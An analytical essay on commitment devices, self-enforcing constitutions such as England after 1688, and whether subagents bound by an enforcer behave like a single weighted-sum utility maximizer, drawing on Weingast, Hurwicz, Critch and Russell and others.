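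A commitment can leave people worse off if they misjudge their own impatience. Suppose someone thinks their *k* is 0.003 and agrees to pay a $50 fine if they take $500 instead of waiting a year for $1,000. If they were right about their *k*, any fine above $22.67 would be enough to make them wait. But if their *k* is really 0.005, the $1,000 feels like only $354 when the time comes, so they take the $500, pay the fine and end up with $450. Only a fine of more than $146 would have made them wait. People who sign a contract like this want to change, but their signing it is poor evidence that it will help them.

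### Whether a person really contains several selves

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide the year's income and is always the next to die. Each favours himself and then loses control to a brother with different priorities. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences.

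Some conflict within a person is needed to explain why they would pay to lose an option. Someone with one stable set of preferences and no uncertainty would never do so, since they could decline the option when the time came. But preferences that change predictably are enough to explain the payment. The explanation does not require several agents that each pursue a goal, just as explaining incomplete preferences does not require a real committee.

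Personal rules also leave open whether a person is one agent or several. Ainslie treats them as bargains between a person's successive interests, but today's choice can be evidence about tomorrow's without any bargaining. Two explanations predict the same choices in Kirby and Guastello's experiment. Participants may have waited because they were cooperating with their future selves, or because each was a single agent who did not want to discover that they were impatient.

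Successive selves also differ from subagents that exist at the same time. Subagents such as A, the wish for leisure, and B, the wish for promotion, can compete over every decision. Shefrin and Thaler claim that a person can be in conflict at a single moment, and Khan and Dhar's finding about guilt gives this some support. But a single agent who weighs pleasure against guilt might make the same choices.

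If A and B are separate, a personal rule can still protect A. Suppose the person never works on Sundays and believes that one exception would lead to many more. If the person values the rule enough to resist B's demands, B may leave Sundays alone. A does not have to punish B, but A's protection depends on the person continuing to believe that one exception would lead to more.

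## Constitutions that hold without an outside enforcer

A person who makes a rule never to work on Sundays is the only judge of whether they have kept it. Similarly, a state can enforce contracts between its citizens, but there is no court above it to enforce its own constitution. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a constitution can succeed only if it is self-enforcing.

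### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can wrong one of two groups, and only joint resistance stops him. In an illustrative example, farmers and merchants start with payoffs of 8 each and the ruler with 2. He then tries to take 3 from the farmers. A group that resists loses 1, and if both resist, the farmers keep their property and the ruler loses his throne.

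| Who resists | Ruler | Farmers | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Only the farmers | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Only the merchants | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Both groups | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave the farmers alone, because he would rather keep his 2 than get nothing. But the merchants do better by not resisting, whatever the farmers do. The farmers know this and don't resist either, so the ruler takes the 3.

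The merchants have a reason to help if they may need the farmers later. Suppose that if the merchants stay at home now, the farmers will never help them and the ruler will take 3 from them in every later round. Staying at home then saves the merchants 1 now but loses them 3 in each later round, so they will help if their discount factor is at least 1/4.

The ruler can respond by sharing the proceeds. If he gives the merchants 1 of the 3 in every round, they get 9 each round by standing aside, compared with 7 now and 8 in each later round if they resist. If they trust him, they will take his offer however patient they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, they should turn it down only if they see more than about a 31% chance that he will instead take 3 from them in every round after this one. According to North and Weingast, for example, England's James II disenfranchised the Whig opposition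 and then, between 1686 and 1688, turned on his own supporters, who joined the opposition in removing him.

A written limit on the ruler helps because both groups then know when to resist. The farmers gain 2 by resisting if the merchants join them and lose 1 if they don't, so they need at least a one-in-three chance of support. Without an agreed limit, the farmers may regard a new tax as robbery while the merchants think it normal. But the groups also have to agree on where to put the limit, and each may want one that mainly protects itself. Weingast says such asymmetries are difficult for citizens to resolve in a decentralized way. His later paper, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), notes that constitutions often come out of crises. A crisis may make agreement easier, since both groups face the same danger at once.

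The people who enforce a constitution also have to know when it has been breached. In Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), citizens can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but each has only private evidence of how well he governs, such as their own standard of living. A farmer whose income falls can't be sure that anyone else has suffered. A cancelled election is a much better signal, because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it.

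### Constitutions as coordination

When the ruler takes 3 from both groups at once, each gets 7 if both resist, 5 if neither does, and 4 if it resists alone. Neither group now gains by deserting the other, so each only needs to know what the other will do. The political theorist Russell Hardin likewise treated constitutions as a means of coordination rather than as contracts in *Why a Constitution?* (1989). Unlike most contracts, a convention of driving on the right hardly needs an enforcer, since a driver who switches to the left puts himself in danger.

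On this view a constitution doesn't need a higher court, but bad arrangements can be as stable as good ones. If each group expects the other to stay at home, neither will resist. A constitution that lets the ruler take 1 from the farmers in every round and nothing from the merchants could also last, much as the folk theorem allows many unequal deals. Coordination alone is not enough when the ruler wrongs only the farmers, because the merchants would rather stay at home even if they knew the farmers would resist.

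Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) consider officials whom a government asks to violate people's rights. They argue that human rights laws can coordinate officials' expectations of one another if the laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows their gist, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Publicizing such laws may therefore increase compliance even if no court applies them. In *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) add that civil servants and police may refuse an unlawful order because they expect the next government to obey the law and not to enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts.

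### Who guards the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz disputed the idea that an equilibrium can enforce itself. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, but Hurwicz (2007) points out in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* that this usually covers only the strategies that the rules permit. He distinguishes the legal game from the *true game*, which also includes illegal moves. A chess player with no good legal move can still steal a piece while the opponent looks away. Enforcement succeeds when players of the true game find legal moves more attractive than illegal ones.

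This criticism applies only partly to Weingast's model, because it already lets the ruler break the rules. But the farmers and merchants may have illegal moves of their own, such as seizing the throne and taxing everyone else.

Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for setting guards over their wives when nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz describes several ways to stop it:

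- A physical device can replace a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people, whom he calls *intervenors*, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or prestige to discourage it in others.
- Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching guard 3.

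Self-interest can be enough to uphold a constitution without an outside enforcer. In one example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials organized a sting and had the corrupt members arrested, which helped the officials' own careers.

The circle of guards most closely resembles a composite agent, since no guard stands above the rest. Hurwicz says it succeeds if being watched makes each guard honest, but the guards might collude. The circle can therefore do without a top guard only if exposing a conspiracy earns a guard more than joining it. For example, if three guards steal a treasure worth 9 together, each gets 3. A reward of 4 for exposing the others would break up the plot, but a reward of 2 would not.

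A leader who wins power with the help of supporters is later tempted to deny what he owes them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a strong leader needs a court or council of supporters for his promises to be believable. Supporters who meet regularly can notice when he cheats one of them, and he has more to fear from the whole group than from the one he cheated.

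### England after 1688

North and Weingast's main case is the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Before then, English kings were poor credit risks. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. A year later he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then received no interest for several years and did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1672, the Crown suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

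A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that concern for his reputation fails to make him repay when he needs money most. Suppose repaying costs him 1 and future credit is worth 0.3 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that credit is worth 2.7 to him today, so he repays. If a war gives him a 30% chance each year of losing his throne, his discount factor falls to 0.63 and the credit is worth only 0.51, so he defaults. A new source of funds can also weaken his reason to repay. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

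After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Many of the people who would lose from a default were represented in Parliament, which could veto it. North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown accepted these limits. Parliament had dethroned both Charles I and James II, so William had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue for him to fight a major war against France.

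North and Weingast think several obstacles kept Parliament from behaving like the kings it had restrained. The Crown had to propose spending and Parliament had to approve it, while the courts were independent of both. The central apparatus earlier kings had used to override property rights had been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed a new one.

Their evidence comes mainly from public borrowing.

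| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Between 1688 and 1697, the English government's debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40%. Lenders also came to accept lower interest rates on long-term loans, from 14% in 1693 to 8% in 1698, 5% in 1721 and 3% in 1731. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

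### The challenge from interest rates

The timing of the fall in interest rates is a problem for this conclusion. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions outside England mattered. Britain paid interest rates no lower than those paid by European countries with weaker protection of property rights, and until around 1780 it had less debt per person than Holland. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that institutional reforms bring no reward in financial markets in the short run.

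North and Weingast's figures fit this better than their summary suggests, since the rate was still 8% ten years after the Revolution and took more than forty years to reach 3%. The growth of the debt is stronger evidence for their view, because a government that lenders deeply distrusted could hardly have borrowed so much. But the Crown had run up over a million pounds of debt before it stopped payment in 1672, so lenders' willingness to lend does not prove that a commitment is secure.

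Seghezza (2015), in *Fiscal capacity and the risk of sovereign debt after the Glorious Revolution*, attributes the late fall in the risk premium to a large increase in excise duties in the early eighteenth century. On this account, the government's ability to pay reassured lenders, in addition to the limits on its freedom to default. This overlaps with the constitutional explanation, because Parliament's willingness to grant taxes was part of the settlement. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, reports that Gregory Clark's 1996 study found no significant effect of the Revolution on the real return to capital, and that later research has taken a more nuanced view.

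The English case is therefore stronger evidence that rival parties can hold one another to a constitution than that outsiders will trust it right away. A subagent that has often lost out may be just as slow to rely on a new agreement, even if the others now have good reason to keep it.

### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster argues that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others. This revised his earlier work, beginning with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which did much to popularize the idea that a nation uses a constitution to bind itself, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

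The English settlement fits the revised view. North and Weingast argue that its designers worried far more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament, and had to force the new institutions on the Crown, often violently. North and Weingast add that if there had been a standing army, the Crown would have controlled it and England's future would probably have been very different.

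On Elster's revised view, constitutions resemble deals inside a composite agent more than resolutions by a single person. When someone resolves never to work on Sundays, a subagent that wants leisure is restraining one that wants promotion. The second subagent may never have agreed to the rule and may look for a way out of it. An observer who sees only a person restraining themselves could easily overestimate how much support the rule has.

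B might still accept the rule if it gets something in return, as William did when Parliament paid for his war. For instance, A could stop interrupting B's work on weekdays. A constitution that only reflects A's present strength will be at risk as soon as B becomes stronger.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on national constitutions going back to the eighteenth century. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of all constitutions will not last twenty years. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

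If the risk of failure were the same every year, a half-life of sixteen years would mean a risk of about 4% a year and an 11% chance of lasting half a century. The chance of surviving for 217 years, the age of the United States constitution when *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* appeared, would be about one in 12,000. Some constitutions are therefore probably much safer than others.

The first agreement between the American states, the Articles of Confederation, failed. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how it made federal measures almost impossible to enforce. Individual states had an incentive to shirk their obligations, and the national government had no reliable revenue of its own. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that the later constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

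They also consider low stakes necessary for a stable constitution. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains that citizens often support action outside the constitution when a government threatens their property or well-being. In the earlier example, the farmers might accept losing 1 to a ruler they dislike but fight to avoid losing 8. A constitution that limits how much people can lose therefore gives the losers less reason to break it. The collector who might lose the egg altogether needs this protection more than John and David do over a pizza.

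These lifespans are discouraging, but they don't measure how often people break constitutions. A country may replace its constitution because all the main parties want a better one, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* notes that it is not obvious how long a constitution should last. Still, the lifespans give little reason to expect agreements without an outside enforcer to last indefinitely, even when the parties write them down and publish them.

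### What subagents would need

Weingast's model requires at least three parties, since someone must be able to join the victim. If a person contains only A and B, nobody can help A when B breaks their agreement, and A has to rely on B's need for A's future cooperation. If the person also contains C, the wish to stay healthy, and B plans the person's week, then B is in the ruler's position and would like to take A's Sundays.

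A and C can deter B only if both see the breach, both regard it as a breach, and both act. Under the ruler's payoffs, B gets 2 for keeping the rule, 5 for a successful breach, and 0 if A and C both resist, so it will keep the rule if the chance of joint resistance is at least 60%. The table assumes that each subagent has an independent 90% chance of completing each of the three steps, except where noted.

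| Conditions | Chance that A and C both resist | B's expected payoff from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps uncertain | 53% | 2.34 |
| A clear rule makes both recognize a breach | 66% | 1.72 |
| A clear rule, and both always see what happened | 81% | 0.95 |

Even fairly reliable subagents would fail to deter B without a clear rule, such as no work on Sundays. Because they share a memory, they should also notice breaches more easily than Fearon's citizens do.

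Acting together may be much harder. Farmers and merchants can withhold taxes or take up arms, but it is less obvious what A and C can do. They might make the person too tired or distracted to work well. But if B controls the person's attention and habits, it may be able to ignore A and C, much as a king with a standing army could have ignored Parliament. Successive selves are even worse off because they never exist at the same time, so yesterday's self can't join tomorrow's in resisting today's.

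C also needs a reason to help A. If B takes only A's Sundays, C is in the merchants' position, and B can offer C an hour at the gym in exchange for not intervening. C should refuse if it expects B to take C's hours next, but a subagent that can't look that far ahead will accept.

The model is most likely to fail if B can change what the other subagents want. James II attempted something similar when he tried to fill Parliament with his own supporters by changing who could vote, but he alarmed landowners of both parties before he had finished. B may not alarm anyone, because a subagent whose wants have changed may no longer object to what it has lost. For example, long working hours can gradually weaken a person's interest in exercise.

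B could keep C from helping A just by weakening C's wish for health. Suppose C loses 1 by resisting B, has a discount factor of 0.5, and expects to lose 3 in every later round if it lets B take A's Sundays. C then has good reason to help A. But if B first reduces C's interest in its own time until the same loss matters less than 1 to C, C will stay out of the dispute. A constitution for subagents would therefore have to protect each subagent's wants as well as its possessions, and A and C would need to notice changes in each other's wants early enough to resist.

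## Is an enforcer of internal deals the same thing as a utility function?

Under a constitution, A, B and C remain separate parties, so each can still try to break it. Wentworth and Lorell expect subagents to go further and make contracts that turn them into a single utility maximizer. Their alternative title of *Why Not Subagents?* for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". If they are right, there may be no real difference between a composite agent with a perfect enforcer and an agent with a utility function.

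The precise claim is that if subagents have the same beliefs and an enforcer holds them to an efficient plan, the composite agent behaves exactly like a weighted-sum maximizer, which maximizes the sum of the subagents' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A plan specifies what to do in every situation that may arise. It is efficient if no other plan would make one subagent better off without making another worse off.

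The claim is about behaviour. A judge who enforces a contract clause by clause may never add up anyone's utility, yet the parties may make the same choices as a utility maximizer.

### Why every efficient plan fits some weights

Suppose, as before, that John and David will receive only one pizza offer, with a 0.6 chance of a swap from mushroom to anchovy and a 0.4 chance of one from anchovy to pepperoni. The last column of the table shows David's expected utility plus twice John's.

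| Contract | David | John | David + 2 × John |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Only David waives his veto | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| David always waives, John with probability 2/3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Both always waive | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Only John waives his veto | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

No contract raises the total above 6.2, so the contract with a probability of 2/3 maximizes this weighted sum. Having no contract gives a lower total, and both men can do better. The contract in which only John waives is also efficient, because no other contract gives David as much, but the sum must put a higher weight on David's utility to select it.

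In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that suitable weights exist for every efficient plan. They consider an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for several parties and can choose between plans at random before it starts. On a graph with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical axis, each plan is a point. By choosing randomly between two plans, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between them. The reachable points therefore form a *convex* region, one with no dents or holes.

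Now take any efficient plan. The points that are better for both men lie above it and to its right, and no plan reaches them. These points also form a convex region, and two convex regions that do not overlap always have a straight line between them. Here the line passes through the efficient plan. Its equation has the form

*v* × David's utility + *w* × John's utility = constant.

Neither *v* nor *w* can be negative, because the line would then cut through the points that are better for both subagents. Every reachable plan lies on the line or on the side with lower weighted sums, so none has a higher weighted sum than the efficient plan. With three subagents, the line becomes a plane, and with more, it becomes a hyperplane.

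Conversely, a plan that maximizes a weighted sum is efficient if every weight is positive. If David's weight were zero, the maximizer would have no reason to give him a better pizza even when John didn't mind.

The proof depends on the random draw. Suppose A and B can choose among three plans. The first gives A 4 and B nothing, the second gives B 4 and A nothing, and the third gives each 1.5. If they cannot draw lots, the third plan is efficient, but no weights select it, because with weights that add up to 1 it scores 1.5, while one of the other two always scores at least 2. If they can toss a coin between the first two plans, each expects 2, and the third is no longer efficient. But the toss helps only if something holds the loser to the result, so the proof assumes that an enforcer can hold both to a randomly chosen plan.

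So far, the weights apply to each man's expected utility. If John and David agree on all the probabilities, we can instead apply the weights to their utilities for each pizza, because the weighted sum of two averages is the average of the weighted sums. This gives a single utility function over pizzas.

Harsanyi's theorem, which Ngo applied to Alice and Bob's cakes, gives the same kind of function but assumes from the start that the group maximizes expected utility. Critch and Russell derive a version of the theorem without that assumption. They show that if the parties share the same beliefs, a plan is efficient if and only if it maximizes, at every step, the expected value of one weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

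When the anchovy offer arrives, John is tempted to have the pair act as if only his utility counted, but the enforcer makes them act on the fixed weights they began with.

### What the weights leave open

The next table shows what a weighted-sum maximizer would do with the pizzas. John's weight is whatever remains after subtracting David's from 1.

| David's weight | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Swap mushroom for anchovy? | Swap anchovy for pepperoni? |
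|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | No | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | Yes | Indifferent |
| 3/4 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | Yes | No |

The contract in which John waives with a probability of 2/3 fits only one set of weights, 1/3 for David and 2/3 for John. At those weights mushroom and anchovy tie, so the maximizer is indifferent between the probabilities. Both men could accept any probability from 1/3 to 1, and the utility function does not determine how they divide the gains.

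An enforcer therefore needs information that the utility function leaves out, since the same weights fit more than one contract. If John and David want equal gains over having no contract, John should waive with probability 2/3. If they want to maximize the product of their gains, as in the standard Nash bargaining solution, John should waive with probability 5/6.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) acknowledges this gap. A choice of weights may select a whole flat side of the frontier, and some points on that side may leave a party worse off than having no agreement. David, for example, would get only 1.4 if John never waived his veto. Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier is curved and each set of weights selects a single point.

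*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* assumes a curved frontier, on the grounds that this loses little generality. That may be reasonable when the parties can adjust an outcome by small amounts. But when they have only a few plans and can draw lots between them, the frontier has straight sides. Any compromise that is not at a corner then involves a tie, as it does with the pizzas.

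### When the subagents disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can be inefficient if the subagents have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from sharing. A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. Whatever the colour, it gives the whole cake to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if hers is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.

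Critch and Russell show that an efficient agent must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake. Alice and Bob would want that too, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

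*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes the parties as essentially betting on the agent's next observation. Suppose a person has a part A that wants leisure and a part B that wants promotion. A expects a real emergency at work in 20% of weeks, and B expects one in 50%. After a week without an emergency, A's weight is multiplied by 0.8 and B's by 0.5, and after a week with one, the factors are 0.2 and 0.5.

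| Week | What happens | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | No emergency | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | No emergency | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Emergency | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | No emergency | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In the insurance example, the weights moved to keep a tempted subagent from leaving. Here they would move even if no subagent could leave, because each one expected to gain from the bet when it agreed to the plan.

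The same rule explains why John and David could not agree on a contract when each thought there was a 70% chance of getting the offer he had to waive. Suppose they start with equal weights. If the anchovy offer comes, John's weight rises to 0.7, because he thought it more likely than David did. Mushroom is then worth 1.7 and anchovy 1.6, so they keep the mushroom. If the pepperoni offer comes, David's weight rises to 0.7. Anchovy is then worth 2.4 and pepperoni 2.3, so they keep the anchovy.

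By their own beliefs, John and David therefore lose nothing if both use their vetoes. But a utility function over pizzas would make them refuse both swaps only if it ranked mushroom at least as high as pepperoni, and both men prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that bets might restore the gains from contracting. John and David could bet if they had something else to stake, but the resulting agent would still need shifting weights.

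Critch and Russell's agent is still a single maximizer in a looser sense. It acts as if a coin flip had put it in one of two worlds before it started. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and her utility is the one to maximize, and in the other the same holds for Bob. As its observations come to fit one world better, the agent gives more weight to that person's utility. Critch notes that many people would say this confuses facts with values. He adds that a person who worked this way might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

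The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that if Bob has seen something Alice has not, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and might give up some of her weight in return for his information. Subagents that share a memory have mostly seen the same things, so a lasting disagreement between them would have to come from how they interpret what they saw.

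Bets also need an enforcer. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would rather have half. Critch and Russell therefore say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

### Enforcers of wasteful contracts

An enforcer makes subagents keep a deal whether or not it is good. If it upheld both vetoes under the original odds, David would get 1.8 and John 1.6, although other contracts would give both of them more. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, would never produce that result. The claim that an enforcer is the same thing as a utility function therefore doesn't hold for enforcers in general.

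The Caprice rule is a less obvious case, since Thornley designed it to avoid waste. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, he noted that an agent that follows the rule cannot be represented as maximizing utility, because its preferences are incomplete. So it seems that an enforcer could hold a committee to the rule without turning the committee into a maximizer, which would be a counterexample to the claim.

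But much depends on how far ahead the committee plans. Suppose the collector and the sentimental member are equally likely to face a choice between the egg and the album or a choice between the egg with a dollar and the album. They have four possible plans.

| If the egg comes without a dollar | If the egg comes with a dollar | Collector expects | Sentimental member expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the egg | Take the egg and the dollar | 10.5 | 0.5 |
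| Take the egg | Take the album | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Take the album | Take the egg and the dollar | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Take the album | Take the album | 0 | 10.0 |

If the committee applies the rule to each choice separately, the rule allows either option each time. The committee can then take the egg when there is no dollar and the album when there is one, which gives each member 5 though both could have had 5.5. If it applies the rule to whole plans before it knows which choice will come, as Thornley and Petersen intend, the rule excludes this plan. Each of the three remaining plans maximizes some weighted sum.

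The Caprice rule is compatible with the identity claim as long as the committee plans for everything it may face. The committee can still choose any of the three plans, but once an enforcer holds it to one, it acts as a maximizer with the right weights would. The claim fails when the committee faces choices it did not plan for, because it may then act on different weights from one choice to the next.

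Incomplete contracts cause the same problem. If subagents A and B have a contract about weekends, an enforcer that only applies its terms doesn't affect how they spend their evenings. That depends on who controls the evenings and how well each subagent bargains, and there is no reason to expect the result to fit the weights behind the weekend deal.

### An arbiter that fills the gaps

Unlike a simple enforcer, an arbiter also settles disputes that the contract does not cover, so it needs a standard for weighing subagent A's interests against subagent B's. The strongest argument for equating the arbiter with a utility function is that an inconsistent standard can make both subagents worse off.

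Suppose two unforeseen cases come up. In one, A could give up 2 so that B gains 3. In the other, A could give up 3 so that B gains 2.

| What the arbiter orders | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| A gives up 3 so that B gains 2 | −3 | +2 |
| A gives up 2 so that B gains 3 | −2 | +3 |

An arbiter that orders only the larger sacrifice leaves each subagent one unit of utility worse off than if it had ordered only the smaller one. To avoid this kind of waste, it has to trade A's utility against B's at the same rate in every case. A fixed rate amounts to a pair of weights, so an arbiter that always avoids this waste acts as a weighted-sum maximizer wherever the contract has a gap.

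An instruction to maximize a given weighted sum would be a short and complete contract. Ngo objects that a full policy does not extend to new problems, but this instruction does. A and B could adopt it without describing any jobs or holidays. Like Maskin and Tirole's contracts about payoffs, it only requires someone to work out what each option is worth to the parties when the choice arises.

That is easiest if the subagents and the arbiter all know every subagent's utilities. Otherwise, the arbiter has to find out what the subagents want and give them a reason to be honest. Critch lists both as unsolved problems for his approach. To get a higher weight, for example, a subagent might exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

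An arbiter can also use a standard that doesn't depend on weights, such as precedent or taking turns. If it rules for A in the case with the smaller sacrifice and then for B in the case with the larger one, the result is the wasteful outcome in the table. But A and B can easily check whether an arbiter is taking turns, while its claim that the weighted sum favours B again is much harder to check. Subagents that distrust the arbiter may therefore accept some waste to get a rule they can verify.

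A concern for fairness complicates the claim further. An arbiter that maximizes the product of the members' utilities, as Garrabrant proposed for the couple choosing a city, also reaches an efficient plan if the couple can draw lots. Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that one can always work backwards from a point on the Pareto frontier to find how much weight each party received. But these weights depend on the available options, so A and B cannot use the weights recovered from one decision to predict how the arbiter will decide the next case.

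### A maximizer that nobody trusts

In the discussion of Ngo's 2025 account of how utility maximizers merge, a commenter used the Pareto frontier to defend merging. If two AIs merge and the result is not on the frontier, they could have chosen a merger that was better for both. They may bargain over which point to choose, but both want to be on the frontier, and they get there only by becoming a maximizer of some weighted sum of their utilities. If the point they want is on a flat part of the frontier, they can toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become. The commenter expected the frontier to curve for agents with realistic preferences, so they would rarely need to toss a coin.

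Ngo replied that the parties may be unable to build the merged agent, though he did not dispute the geometry. In his marriage example, one partner could take charge on condition that the other's wishes count equally. This would prevent clashing decisions and reach the Pareto frontier, but the other partner would have little reason to trust the first to keep that condition. Ngo therefore considers only mergers that the parties can build from the agents they already have, and thinks these need a standard of rationality other than Pareto efficiency.

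The following payoffs show how much trust the merger would need.

| Arrangement | Partner in charge | Other partner |
|---|---|---|
| One partner in charge, who keeps to the condition | 6 | 6 |
| One partner in charge, who ignores it | 9 | 1 |
| Each handles some of the decisions | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The other partner would agree to the merger only if they thought the condition had at least a 90% chance of holding. An outside enforcer could guarantee the condition. This would raise the couple's total from 11 to 12, so the enforcer is worth having only if using it takes less than 1 from that total.

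The commenter's argument describes the best deal available when enforcement is reliable and uses no resources, while Ngo is concerned with the best deal the parties can uphold. One could reconcile the two by counting only deals that the couple can uphold. Sharing the decisions then maximizes the sum of their utilities, because the arrangement worth 12 is not available. But this preserves only a weaker version of the claim that the enforcer and the utility function are the same thing. Someone watching the couple would see their decisions clash, and could not explain this by a utility function over the results without also knowing whom each partner trusts.

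Secure joint construction, in which the parties build a successor together and then shut down, would remove the need for trust. Where such construction is impossible, as it probably is for the parts of a person, an enforcer and a utility function solve different problems. The utility function specifies what the composite should do, and the enforcer must stop whoever carries this out from doing something else.

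### When a group counts as one agent

The identity claim can be made true of every composite agent by letting outcomes include complete histories, because one can then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Even the veto committee then counts as a maximizer that prefers to end up with mushroom if it began with mushroom and with anchovy if it began with anchovy. But since a utility function of this kind can be made to fit any behaviour, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

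*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes a similar point about an agent that gives every outcome the same utility. Any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so the description fits any system and is never useful. In the paper's framework, a non-trivial agent must at least behave differently when its circumstances change.

Under one approach, a group counts as a single agent if treating it as one successfully predicts what it will do. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent. The simpler model must predict correctly both when nobody interferes and after someone changes the members' preferences or situation. A utility function that only summarizes past behaviour would fail this test.

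The test can separate an enforcer from a utility function even if both have led to the same choices so far. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and someone offers them pepperoni, but they have just learned of a 60% chance that somebody will soon offer sausage for mushroom. With weights of 1/3 for David and 2/3 for John, sausage is worth 4, pepperoni 2.67 and mushroom 1.67, so keeping the mushroom is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.67, or 3.07. A maximizer would therefore keep the mushroom, while an enforcer that holds the two men to a fixed ranking of pizzas would make them take the pepperoni.

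Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if none of the parts of a group adjusts its policy when something else in the system changes, the group is not a non-trivial agent either. An enforcer that freezes every subagent's behaviour could therefore keep a deal intact without producing anything that acts like a utility maximizer.

A group can also have a utility function without an enforcer. Jørgensen and colleagues' example is a common design for learning systems, in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward, but the system as a whole behaves as if it aims at reward. The actor and critic have made no deal that needs enforcing. The system's goal comes from how the designer connected them.

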